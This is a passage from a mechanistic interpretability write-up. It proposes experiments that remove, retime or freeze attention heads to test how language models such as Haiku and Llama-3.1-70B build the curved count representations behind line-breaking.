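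Choosing heads that write strongly in the relevant directions makes it more likely that their sum will resemble the curve. Gurnee and colleagues chose layer-0 heads that matter for counting, and Dunefsky and colleagues chose three Llama heads by the size of their output. The heads left out could also have a large combined effect, even if each one is weak. If 40 of them each moved the vector by 2 percent of the curve's range in the same direction, together they would move it by 80 percent.

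The $R^2$ of 0.93 for the five Haiku heads doesn't measure how much of the bend they supply. One could test this by subtracting their five average paths from the curve after layer 0 and examining the shape that remains. If the remainder were nearly constant, the five heads would account for the curve. Choosing the heads on one set of texts and measuring the remainder on another would guard against selection effects.

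### Removing, retiming and freezing heads

None of the studies of count curves discussed here removes an individual head or changes its timing and then measures how the curve changes. When these studies intervene on activations, they change all or part of the summed representation rather than individual heads.

The earlier example with three perpendicular heads, which respond over tokens 0 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 12, shows what such experiments should find. Fixing a head's output at its average, rather than at zero, removes its variation without moving the vector to an unusual place.

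| Change to the heads | Length of path | Distance between ends | Greatest distance from the straight line between them | Counts that become identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.73 | 0.82 | None |
| Hold the second head at its average | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4 to 8 |
| Give all heads the same timing, 0 to 12 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 | None |
| Swap the timing of the first and third heads | 3 | 1.73 | 0.82 | None |
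| Hold all heads at their averages | 0 | 0 | – | All |

If the sum of heads causes the curve, removing one head should remove one bend and make the model worse at distinguishing one range of counts. In Haiku, L0H1 shifts its attention away from the newline between about the fourth and twelfth tokens, or roughly 18 to 54 characters into the line. Holding its output constant should make counts in that range harder to distinguish and barely affect counts above 60. Line-break errors should increase at line widths of 20 to 50 and hardly at all at 100 or more. Holding the output constant only at tokens within the current line, and not at newlines, would avoid disturbing the measurement of line width.

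Directly after layer-0 attention, the curve is an exact sum, so one can calculate the effect of removing a head without running the experiment. The experiment is useful for testing whether the predicted change persists in the layer-2 curve and in the model's line breaks, because layer-1 heads might restore part of the lost information. A separate run that holds the MLP outputs at their averages would show how much of the bend comes from the MLPs.

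Retiming the heads would test the role of staggering more directly. This means replacing every head's attention to the newline with the same function of position and distributing the rest of its attention over the other tokens in the original proportions. If each head effectively has two fixed sources, the summed path should become straight. If it stays curved, some of the bend must come from changes in what the heads read. Swapping timings between heads would be a useful control. It disturbs attention about as much but keeps the staggering, so the path should stay curved. Measuring only newline predictions would not be enough, because later layers have learned to use the original curve and might fail on a straight one even if it contained the same information.

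Curvature in layer 1 could come from its heads' changing attention or from the layer-0 curve they read, and freezing the attention weights would separate the two. The heads would still read the original layer-0 curve, but with fixed attention to the newline and to each of the most recent tokens, they could output only linear images of it. Any bend that remained would come from their inputs, and any that disappeared must depend on their changing attention. Freezing the weights in layer 0 should shrink each head's average path almost to a point, because only small differences in the average tokens it reads would remain.

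Outside researchers would have to run these experiments on open models. Gurnee and colleagues have shared attribution graphs of a line-break prompt for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which could help find counting heads in those models.

Llama-3.1-70B allows an even simpler retiming test for the countdown. Its three countdown heads differ in where they attend only through their queries. If one copies L18H24's query to L18H28 and L18H30 at every position, all three get the same attention weight $\alpha(t)$ on "-word". What they write from that token is then

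$$\alpha(t)\,\big(W_O^{24} + W_O^{28} + W_O^{30}\big)\,y,$$

which stays on a straight line whatever shape $\alpha(t)$ has. Comparing this path with the original one would show exactly how much of the bend in these contributions comes from the heads' different timing.
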